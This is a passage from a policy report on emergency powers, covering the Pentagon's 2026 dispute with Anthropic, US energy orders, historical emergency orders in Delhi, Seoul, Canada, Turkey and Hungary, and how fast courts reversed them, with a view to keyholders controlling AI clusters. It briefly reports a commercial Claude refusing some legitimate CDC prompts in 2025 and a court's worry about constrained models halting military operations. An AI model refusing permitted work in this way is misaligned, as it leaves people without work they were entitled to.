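|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Issued, then revoked in January 2025 | Reports on large training runs and clusters |
| January to October 2026 | Energy Department orders on back-up power | Issued under emergency powers | Running on their own generators if the grid operator said so |
| 24 February 2026 | Warning to Anthropic about the DPA | Threat, not carried out | Nothing |
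| 27 February to 4 March 2026 | Designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | Issued under procurement law | Nothing, but it shut Anthropic out of military contracts |
| 20 April 2026 | DPA findings on energy infrastructure | Issued | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Talks about using the DPA to put pressure on Nvidia's board | Reported by the press, denied by the Pentagon | Nothing |

### The 2023 reporting rule

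Biden's order relied on the DPA's power to collect information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, which was above public estimates for any model at the time, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips, had to report its location and total computing power.

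The government began applying the rule in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Companies had to disclose their test results, but the tests had no common standard. The Commerce Department also drafted a rule for American cloud companies that rent servers to foreign AI developers. The draft relied on IEEPA and the long-running emergency over cyberattacks, and it was still a proposal when Biden left office. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

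The reporting rule applied the DPA to AI companies without a declared emergency. It did not let the government use or shut down anyone's chips, but a government that wanted to take over compute would first need to know where the clusters were.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account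 for what AI makes possible. Anthropic could neither enforce the two limits technically nor see how the military used the model.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats on the day of the meeting.

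The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the DPA would have kept Claude in military systems and the designation would remove it. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case in California, observed that using the DPA would have meant the company was essential to national security "rather than a threat to it". In principle a supplier can be both, since an army that depends on one company has reason to fear that the company will let it down.

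Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress had not passed the act to give the administration "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She and Senator Andy Kim warned that using the act this way would destroy its bipartisan support. That support matters because Congress has to keep renewing the act.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted to announce the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

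Federal agencies began to comply that Friday. The government's personnel office immediately blocked access to Claude, and the agency that runs federal purchasing suspended Anthropic's models. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's cited a statute. Anthropic did not receive the formal designation until 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

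### A purchasing decision with a penalty attached

Hegseth based the designation on two procurement laws, which govern what the government buys, rather than issuing an emergency order. One, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from concerns in 2010 about sabotage of military computer systems and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive ones. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) describes the other, a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Neither law depends on a declared emergency or can force a company to supply anything. Anthropic stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue, but it kept control of its model and its terms.

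The two posts came closer to compulsion than the designation did. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Nobody tested these threats, because Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

One of the Pentagon's reasons for the designation could also apply to keyholders. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this complaint to a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. A keyholder,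 however, would have an approval role, enforced by hardware. Officials who saw having to call the company as a security risk would probably object more strongly to a licence that expires.

### Two courts reached different answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the appeals court. In the California case, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

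On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond section 3252. That section covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system and does not allow a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Lin also reasoned that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have threatened to use the DPA to compel the company's services.

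On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

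Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, but they give different accounts of why the government acted. Lin's is more convincing on sabotage, since the government had no evidence that Anthropic could reach a model once the military was running it. The majority's worry about constrained models is harder to dismiss. Before delivering a model, a developer can train it to refuse certain tasks, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the evidence doesn't suggest malice. Still, a court that accepts this worry would probably sympathize with a government complaint that three keyholders could halt a military cluster.

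On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

### Orders about energy

On 20 April Trump issued five DPA determinations on energy. The one on large infrastructure, the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), found that the market would not build enough in time and directed the energy secretary to make purchases and offer finance. The text never mentions data centres, although ENR, an engineering trade magazine, cites their growing demand for electricity as part of the background. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* explains that the determinations do not directly require companies to do anything.

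The declared emergency did have a legal use here, because the DPA lets a president skip several conditions on this spending during a national emergency, or when he finds that a shortage would severely impair national defence. Trump cited both grounds, including the energy emergency he had declared on his first day back in office.

The Energy Department's orders on back-up power, under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, were compulsory. On 12 October the department issued Order No. 202-26-50 to PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM had asked for the order the day before. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) says the order let PJM direct back-up generators to run from 13 to 16 October, as a last resort before or during the most serious level of grid alert. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent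 blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) says PJM could move large electricity users to back-up power.

The October order followed a pattern that began in January, when the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-06* (2026) gave PJM a similar power during a winter storm and named data centres, including those of the biggest cloud companies. An order for the Texas grid that month exempted generators serving critical needs, including some at defence sites, according to Click2Houston (2026). Between May and October the department issued or extended twelve more such orders, covering PJM, another regional grid and the utility Duke Energy. At least one, the department's *DOE Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), required back-up generators, as well as PJM, to comply.

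There is little sign that officials used these orders as a pretext. Grid operators or utilities asked for them, they usually lasted a few days, and they applied to large electricity users in general. The emergency power also has a long record of ordinary use. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* counts 39 events that prompted its use between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 of them weather-related. Any danger the orders pose to keyholder arrangements may come from habit, because an operator that has followed a dozen reasonable emergency orders might check the next one less carefully, even if it concerned the chips.

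### The report about Nvidia

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, resigned in November 2026, and the company reinstated him eleven days later. The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the DPA to pressure Nvidia's board to bring him back. The act does not let a president choose a company's executives, but one unnamed official told the newspaper that the government could use it to shift Nvidia's production to military projects. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* describes those projects as less profitable.

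The Pentagon denies this. A defence official said the discussions "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor the two other officials named in the report had made such a proposal (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The public evidence does not settle who is right. The ultimatum to Anthropic makes the report easier to believe, but it is not evidence that the later talks took place.

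Even if they did, there is no evidence that anyone made the threat to Nvidia's directors. Trump said he had "convinced them" to restore Huang. Vice President JD Vance reportedly helped assure them that the administration did not see Huang as a security threat.

### Production law as bargaining pressure

Officials reportedly wanted to remove Anthropic's contract terms, which the DPA may not have allowed, and to appoint Nvidia's chief executive, which it certainly did not allow. A threat avoids this problem because the official does not have to specify an order. Anthropic had three days to respond to a warning that lacked the details a formal priority order must contain.

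Anthropic did not give in to the threat, and the threat later helped the company in court. But one refusal is weak evidence that such threats fail, because a company that gives in to a private threat has little reason to publicise it. Anthropic could also afford lawyers and a long fight, while a retired judge acting as a keyholder might give in much sooner.

The government's case is that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company, as Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that commanders face uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The public can vote out a president but not a chief executive, and Congress can change the law on weapons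 and surveillance. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It is a weaker reason to compel Anthropic to sell, since Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. Compelling a company would be easier to defend if it alone had a capability the country urgently needed. The government's later interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, suggests this could happen.

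The argument about elected authority is also somewhat weaker against keyholders appointed under a statute. If Congress had given a judge and an opposition nominee a say over a cluster, a president who overrode them would also be overriding a decision by elected officials.

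## What have emergency governments demanded of people who run infrastructure or hold assets?

A keyholder would have more in common with a power company manager, a banker or a company director than with the soldiers and police officers who usually carry out emergency orders. Managers, bankers and directors control something the government wants, and they have jobs and licences to lose. During emergencies, leaders in Delhi and Seoul wanted the press's utilities cut off. Canada's government wanted banks to freeze protesters' accounts, and the governments of Turkey and Hungary took over companies.

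### Cutting off Delhi's newspapers

On the night of 25 June 1975, Indira Gandhi's government needed to keep the arrests of opposition leaders out of the next morning's papers, but it had no censorship rules ready. Many of Delhi's newspapers were printed on one street, which got its power from the Delhi Electric Supply Undertaking. Krishan Chand, the lieutenant governor who ran Delhi for the central government, told the utility's general manager, B.N. Mehrotra, to cut off power to the presses.

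The Shah Commission found that the order was oral. Its first interim report, quoted in The Leaflet's *Predicament of the press during the Emergency* (2022), says that Mehrotra had no authority to disconnect customers without notice and that the law set out a clear procedure. The utility cut the power for "security reasons", without a formal order.

One of Gandhi's own advisers, Siddhartha Shankar Ray, had already raised a legal objection. Ray, a lawyer and the chief minister of West Bengal, had found her the rule for bypassing the cabinet. According to Outlook India's *Dark Chapter & Worse* (2015), when he heard about orders to lock the high courts and cut off the newspapers' electricity, he objected that the government could not act until it had framed rules. Gandhi assured him that she would stop these measures, but the electricity was still cut, as her son Sanjay wanted. Ray was hardly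 a defender of civil liberties, since he had been planning mass arrests in January.

The president signed the proclamation shortly before midnight, and it is unclear whether the power went off before or after that. The plan to cut it certainly came first, because Chand had discussed it with Sanjay Gandhi and two others at the prime minister's house that evening. The exact time matters little to Mehrotra's legal position, because the proclamation did not repeal the rule about notice.

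The head of Delhi's main jail also had to prepare without knowing the real purpose. According to Outlook India, the city's chief secretary visited that evening and told him to expect 200 "Naga prisoners", meaning people from India's north-east, by morning. The police were actually about to arrest Gandhi's political opponents.

The power cut missed several newspapers. The Hindustan Times and The Statesman were in a different municipal area, where the planners had not arranged a cut. According to Open Magazine, The Motherland, an opposition party's paper, also kept its electricity and printed full details of the arrests, while the Congress party's National Herald lost power. The Hindustan Times printed only a couple of thousand copies of its late edition before some of its press workers shut down the print run. Officials extended the cut the next day. Power returned about three days later,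 once the censors were ready, according to ThePrint.

The government therefore needed Mehrotra's help for only a few days, especially one night. If he had insisted on written instructions and the legal notice period, more newspapers might have reached readers with news of the arrests. Chand could also have dismissed Mehrotra or gone to one of his subordinates.

No court punished anyone for the cut. Parliament did not set up special courts for Emergency cases until May 1979, according to a note published with the Shah Commission's final report, and those courts never held a trial.

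### The same demand in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and told his interior minister, Lee Sang-min, to have water and electricity cut off at news organisations that had criticised him. Lee passed the orders to the country's police and fire chiefs, according to the Associated Press's *South Korea's former interior minister gets 7-year sentence for aiding martial law* (2026).

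Lee seems to have instructed the head of the National Fire Agency orally. Asia Business Daily's *Nine-Year Sentence in Second Trial for 'Martial Law Involvement'* reports that he told the fire chief to "cooperate appropriately if contacted by the police". These words do not identify a building or an action, but the judges treated them as evidence of Lee's part in an insurrection because they also found that Yoon had ordered him to cut off the media.

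Nobody carried out the water and electricity cuts. *Former South Korean justice minister gets 25-year prison term* (Kim, 2026) describes how members of the National Assembly broke through a blockade of soldiers and voted to overturn martial law, which the cabinet lifted after about six hours. The Israel Democracy Institute gives some of the credit to hesitation within the security forces. There is no comparable evidence that the people responsible for water and electricity refused, and they may have run out of time.

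In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Lee to seven years in prison for taking part in an insurrection and for lying at Yoon's impeachment hearings about the orders. Judge Ryu Kyung-jin reasoned that force against critical media "weakens public opposition to the insurrection", according to GDN Online. The judge acquitted Lee of abusing his power because evidence was lacking, Newsday (2026) reports. In May, the Seoul High Court upheld the lower court's decisions overall but raised the sentence to nine years. It agreed with prosecutors that seven years was too lenient, according to The Star's *Seoul court extends ex-minister's term in martial law case* (2026). Both sides then appealed.

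Other ministers also made administrative demands. Park Sung-jae, the justice minister, had his officials assess how many detainees the prisons could hold and told immigration officers to stand by for travel bans. In June a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for Yoon in the first of several martial law cases to reach it, according to Associated Press' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

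The law on officials' liability for their part that night is still developing. Han Duck-soo, the prime minister at the time, was first sentenced to 23 years in prison, later reduced to 15. AFP's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court overturned the sentence on 19 November. Even so, officials who receive such an instruction now have clear evidence that obeying a president can lead to prison, at least if the president fails. In Delhi, by contrast, Gandhi returned to power and the officials involved faced no trial.

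### Frozen accounts in Canada

In February 2022, protesters against pandemic rules blocked several Canadian border crossings and brought hundreds of vehicles into Ottawa. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency, the first use of the Emergencies Act since Parliament passed it in 1988.

Mondaq's *Freedom Convoy Federal Court of Appeal upholds finding of no emergency* explains that a written economic order then required banks and other institutions to freeze the assets of "designated persons". They also had to report those people's assets and proposed transactions to the federal police or the intelligence service. Anyone who broke the emergency rules could be fined or imprisoned.

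The banks did not need a court order to freeze an account. A designated person was anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in a banned assembly or certain related activities, so a bank might have to decide whether a customer fitted the definition. Freezing the account was the safer choice for the bank, because hesitating risked a penalty and the emergency order barred civil suits against banks for complying.

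Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million, according to the public inquiry that followed. The government revoked the emergency on 23 February, nine days after declaring it.

The inquiry, under Justice Paul Rouleau, concluded in 2023 that the cabinet had met the legal threshold for invoking the Emergencies Act. In 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that it had not. But he also wrote that had he been at the ministers' tables he "may have agreed that it was necessary", as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*.

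In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling that the declaration was unreasonable. According to National Magazine's *Federal Court of Appeal says use of Emergencies Act was overreach*, the court also found that parts of the emergency rules infringed freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable search and seizure. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) says the system for freezing accounts and sharing customers' information violated the search and seizure protection.

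A bank's lawyers could not reasonably have predicted this in February 2022. An elected government had published the order, the blockades were real, and the lawyers had criminal penalties to consider. Mosley's candour suggests that even a careful judge might have got the question wrong under that pressure.

### New managers for Turkish companies

Turkey's government replaced the people in charge of companies, so it did not need their cooperation. It declared a state of emergency on 20 July 2016, five days after a failed coup that it blamed on the cleric Fethullah Gülen's movement. Courts had already put trustees in charge of some companies they suspected of links to the movement. A decree of 1 September transferred the trustees' powers to the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund, a state body that normally protects bank customers.

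Daily Sabah's *FETÖ-linked firms to be nationalized* (2016), an article in a pro-government newspaper, lists the mining company Koza Altın among the affected firms. The fund could sell or close a company if it judged that the company could not continue because of its finances, ownership structure or market conditions. By 4 October the fund had taken charge of 252 companies, according to Al-Monitor (2016). Later that month the government seized 28 more in two provinces within a week.

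By May 2017, Turkish authorities had seized or appointed administrators to 879 companies. Reuters' *Turkey seized 879 companies since failed coup, worth 40.3 bln lira* reports that these companies had about $11.3 billion in assets and nearly 45,000 employees. The authorities had also shut down 147 media companies. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey took control of 784 companies over alleged Gülen links* gives a later official total of 784. The counts may use different definitions, but the authorities clearly controlled several hundred businesses.

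Under Article 6 of another emergency decree, *KHK 677* (2017), organisations that the government had closed for alleged links to terrorism "may under no circumstances claim compensation". This rule applied to closed organisations, not to every company under a trustee.

The trusteeships outlasted the emergency, which ended in July 2018. Lepan (2020), in *4 years on, trustee-run firms continue adding to Turkish economy*, reports that the fund was still running 796 companies two years later and presents their profits as a success. At the end of 2025 the companies it managed had total assets of 880 billion lira, about $20 billion, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's state trustee fund nears $20 billion in assets*. The total had more than quadrupled in a year, partly because of inflation. Much of it came from newer criminal investigations, in which prosecutors routinely used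 a method the government had expanded under the emergency.

Judges continued to take part. In one case described by Turkey's Constitutional Court, a magistrates' judge appointed the fund as trustee of three aviation companies, citing a strong suspicion that the suspects had profited from crime. But the Israel Democracy Institute notes that the government carried out mass purges of the judiciary during the emergency, so a judge's approval was weaker evidence of independent review than before.

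The decree of September 2016 is a worrying precedent for keyholders because it displaced court-appointed trustees. Those trustees may not have been neutral, but they had a legal mandate to run the companies, and the government transferred that mandate to its own fund without needing their agreement. A retired judge who held a key under a similar appointment could lose it the same way, unless the hardware recognised only her key.

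### A box maker in Hungary

Hungary's government used the same approach on a much smaller scale. On 17 April 2020, about five weeks after declaring a state of danger over COVID-19, it used Government Decree 128/2020 to put Kartonpack, a listed packaging manufacturer, under state supervision. DLA Piper notes that the government had classified the company as critical infrastructure. The classification had some basis, because food and medicine need packaging, but it did not require the government to replace the directors.

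The decree gave a government commissioner some of the shareholders' rights, including the power to replace both of the company's boards. He could also end the company's contracts and join talks with its lenders, according to Lakatos, Köves' *Government uses emergency powers to take over management of a public company*. European Journalists' *New Step of Orban's March Towards Authoritarianism*, a hostile account, says the government immediately replaced the manager and board members with people who included Fidesz members and lawyers who had worked for the party's politicians.

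Most companies covered by Hungary's pandemic measures seem to have been treated more lightly than Kartonpack. A military task force had been overseeing a growing list of firms since March. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Update on military supervision of private companies under COVID-19* (2020) cites a government notice that 104 companies, including Kartonpack, were under state control by 17 April. The law firm Lakatos, Köves describes the Kartonpack decree as a separate measure, additional to the task force's work. The government could use the task force to supervise a company it considered essential without replacing its management.

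### Comparing the five orders

| Case | Who gave the order, and to whom | Form | Timing | What was done | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi, 1975 | The lieutenant governor, to a utility manager | Oral | The night of the proclamation, after planning that evening | The utility cut power to most newspapers | An inquiry found no legal authority, but no trials took place |
| Seoul, 2024 | The president, through his interior minister, to police and fire chiefs | Apparently oral | After the declaration | Nothing, because martial law ended | The minister received nine years on appeal |
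| Canada, 2022 | The federal government, to banks and other institutions | Written | After the declaration | Banks froze about 280 accounts | Two courts ruled against the government |
| Turkey, from 2016 | The government, over the heads of trustees and owners | Written decrees | From six weeks into the emergency | A state fund took over hundreds of companies | Trusteeships continued after the emergency |
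| Hungary, 2020 | The government, over the heads of a company's owners | Written decree | Five weeks into the emergency | A commissioner gained power over the company | Government appointees replaced its managers |

Among these cases, officials gave oral orders only in Delhi and Seoul, where they wanted a result within hours. A written order to Mehrotra would have had to cite a law, and no law let him cut off a newspaper without notice. An oral order also leaves the person who obeys it with less proof of who gave it. But the Turkish and Hungarian decrees show that a published order can do more lasting damage than an oral one, so insisting on written orders would protect keyholders against only some of these methods.

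Speed is also a weak sign of abuse. Canada's government acted quickly because trucks were blocking the border, and the American orders on back-up power often took effect within a day, while the takeovers in Turkey continued for years. Governments hurried when delay would have defeated their purpose, whether they wanted to clear a road or keep news from voters.

Legal immunity does little to distinguish Canada from the authoritarian cases. Turkey's first emergency decree gave immunity to the officials who carried it out, and Canada's order gave it to banks. The US Defense Production Act protects companies in much the same way.

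Court approval is an even less reliable guide, and it is useful only when the judge is free to refuse. Keyholders who obeyed only orders signed by a judge would have rejected Canada's order and accepted some of Turkey's trusteeships.

### What set Canada apart

The Canadian order left the banks' managers in their jobs and the frozen money in its owners' names. The government could reverse the freeze by telling the banks to release the accounts, although a customer who had missed a rent payment in the meantime would still have been harmed. In Turkey and Hungary, the new managers could sell assets or end contracts, and the original owners might never recover what they lost.

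By law, Canada's public order emergency would also expire after 30 days unless the government extended it. A banker deciding whether to obey on the first day could have used this time limit and the emergency's limited scope as evidence of the government's intentions. The banker could not have known that the government would revoke the emergency after nine days or that the courts would rule against it.

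The order was still aimed at people protesting against government policy, which makes Canada more like Delhi than its reputation for good government might suggest. A crucial difference is that freezing the accounts did not stop newspapers from reporting the dispute, opposition parties from organising or judges from hearing the case. The power cut in Delhi was meant to stop the public from learning that opposition leaders were in jail, and the planned cuts in Seoul would have made it harder to report an attack on the legislature.

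Delhi, Seoul and Canada offer better evidence about stop orders than about unlock orders, because their governments asked people to withhold a service. Mehrotra could comply by having a supply switched off. A government that wants to use an AI cluster needs the machines to keep running and enough keyholders to approve what it runs on them. Turkey and Hungary are closer to that situation, because their governments wanted working companies under their own control, and both replaced the people in charge.

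## How quickly have courts and legislatures stopped emergency orders?

Signing an unlock order under protest and suing afterwards works only if a court acts before the cluster is used to do something irreversible. Companies won two American cases against emergency orders, one over steel mills and one over tariffs, but the first took 55 days and the second took more than a year.

### The steel mills, 1952

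In early 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were preparing to strike. They put off the strike for more than three months while federal officials tried to settle the dispute. On 8 April, hours before the union's new deadline, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States (Justices Black and Jackson, 1952, *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*). The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

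Truman had three statutes he might have used. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him seek a court order sending the strikers back to work for 80 days, but Congress had passed it over his veto, and people saw it as hostile to labour, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He could also have tried to take the mills under the Selective Service Act or Title II of the DPA, which was then still in force. The government admitted that it had not met either law's conditions, and called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". It argued that the Constitution itself gave the president enough power.

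On 9 April a judge refused to halt the seizure, partly because the companies could claim damages later. On 30 April another judge ordered the government to end it, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May without waiting for the appeals court's decision, and heard arguments on 12 May. On 2 June it ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

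Black's opinion for the court held that the president needed authority from the Constitution or Congress and had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to settle labour disputes, and had refused. The court also declined to make the companies wait for compensation, because it expected the seizure to cause damage that would be "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement", according to the summary printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*.

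Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than Black's. As Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* explains, courts often use its three categories to decide whether a president has exceeded his authority:

1. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he is doing.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer is uncertain.
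3. His power is weakest when he acts against the express or implied will of Congress.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set procedures for this kind of crisis and Truman had followed none of them. An order that overrode keyholders appointed under a statute, and cited only "national security", would probably belong there too. The government could make a good case that a properly drafted DPA order belonged in the first category, and a court would need longer to decide whether the act's wording covered it.

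The steel case moved quickly because it depended on a question of law and because the Supreme Court took it before the appeals court had ruled. From 3 May, while the case was pending, the Supreme Court also limited the damage by barring Sawyer from changing the workers' pay or conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. After the ruling the companies got their mills back, and the steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

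### The tariffs of 2025

On 1 February 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to order tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing an emergency over illegal drugs. The first rates were 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 per cent on most Chinese ones, according to *The Supreme Court Update* (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026). On 2 April he also declared trade deficits an emergency and announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from almost every country.

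The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs on 28 May, 116 days after the first orders. An appeals court suspended the ruling the next day. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyer argued that IEEPA confined tariffs to urgent threats but that judges could not examine whether a threat existed. One judge replied, "If they're not reviewable, how are they limits?", according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. On 29 August the appeals court agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but left them in place so that the government could appeal to the Supreme Court.

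The Supreme Court heard the case on 5 November and decided it on 20 February 2026, 384 days after the first orders. The 107 days between hearing and ruling were almost twice as long as the whole steel case. The court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The act lets a president "regulate" imports, and the majority distinguished that from the power to tax, which belongs to Congress (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*).

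The ruling ended the tariffs but left the declared emergency over trade deficits in force, and Trump renewed it a month later. It also left the refunds to the trade court. Customs officials had collected about $166 billion from more than 330,000 importers, according to Liberty Justice Center's *Project TERRA*. Katten's *The $166 Billion Question* reports that they opened an online refund system on 20 April. The law firm Troutman later reported that over $86 billion, slightly more than half, had been paid back. The government has appealed over some of the rest, disputing refunds on older payments that customs had already finalised if the importer did not bring its own lawsuit, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … Securing Refunds for Finally Liquidated Entries*.

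An unlawful tax is one of the easiest harms to reverse, because the government knew who had paid and how much, and could return the money with interest. But it still had to handle refunds for about 53 million shipments, and a refund is little help to a business that closed while waiting for it.

### How Congress can end an emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each house, without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court took this power away in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about a foreign student whom the House had voted to deport. The court held that Congress could change people's legal position only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president to sign or veto.

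Congress amended the act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. Diamond (2026) calls this requirement "effectively insurmountable" in *One Emergency After Another*.

The act gives a committee in each house 15 days to report on the resolution. The full house then has three days to vote, unless it decides otherwise. A minority of senators cannot block the resolution by prolonging debate. Even on this timetable, the resolution could take 36 days to reach the president, who could then veto it.

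On 15 February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern US border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Both houses had voted to end the emergency by 14 March, 27 days later, but Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. On 26 March the House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. A second attempt that autumn also failed. President Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, 705 days after it began, and Trump reinstated it when he returned to office in January 2025.

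The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists only one emergency that ended by joint resolution, the COVID-19 emergency. It had lasted three years, and Biden signed the resolution a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. The act requires both houses to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but according to The Preamble, Congress has almost never done so.

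As a result, emergencies accumulate. A Senate committee in the 1970s was appalled to find four in effect, according to the Cato Institute. By February 2019 there were 30 (Aftergood, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, 2019). The Brennan Center's June 2026 list has 91 declarations, about 50 of them still in force, and in August Trump declared another over the security of the electricity grid (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and Trump extended it for another year on 3 November (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran*, 2026).

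Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and groups, and presidents of both parties declared them. They are still a poor sign for a keyholder who hopes Congress will step in.

The ARTICLE ONE Act would end each new emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. After the November 2026 elections, Somin (*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, 2026) urged Congress to use its opportunity to start limiting these powers. Diamond had expected Trump to veto any such bill, in which case the reform would also need a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

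### From order to correction

The times below run from each order to the decision that ended or suspended it, or that found it unlawful if it was no longer in effect. The action against Anthropic relied on procurement law, but it is the closest American example involving an AI company.

| Order | What corrected it | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martial law in Seoul, 2024 | A vote of the National Assembly | About six hours | Criminal trials of those responsible |
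| German budget decree, July 1930 | A vote of the Reichstag | 2 days | The president dissolved the Reichstag and reissued the measures |
| National Guard deployment in Oregon, 2025 | A trial judge's temporary order | About a week | Appeals by the government |
| Ban on Anthropic, February 2026 | A trial judge's temporary order | 27 days | A second designation, still in force |
| Seizure of US steel mills, 1952 | The Supreme Court | 55 days | The labour dispute |
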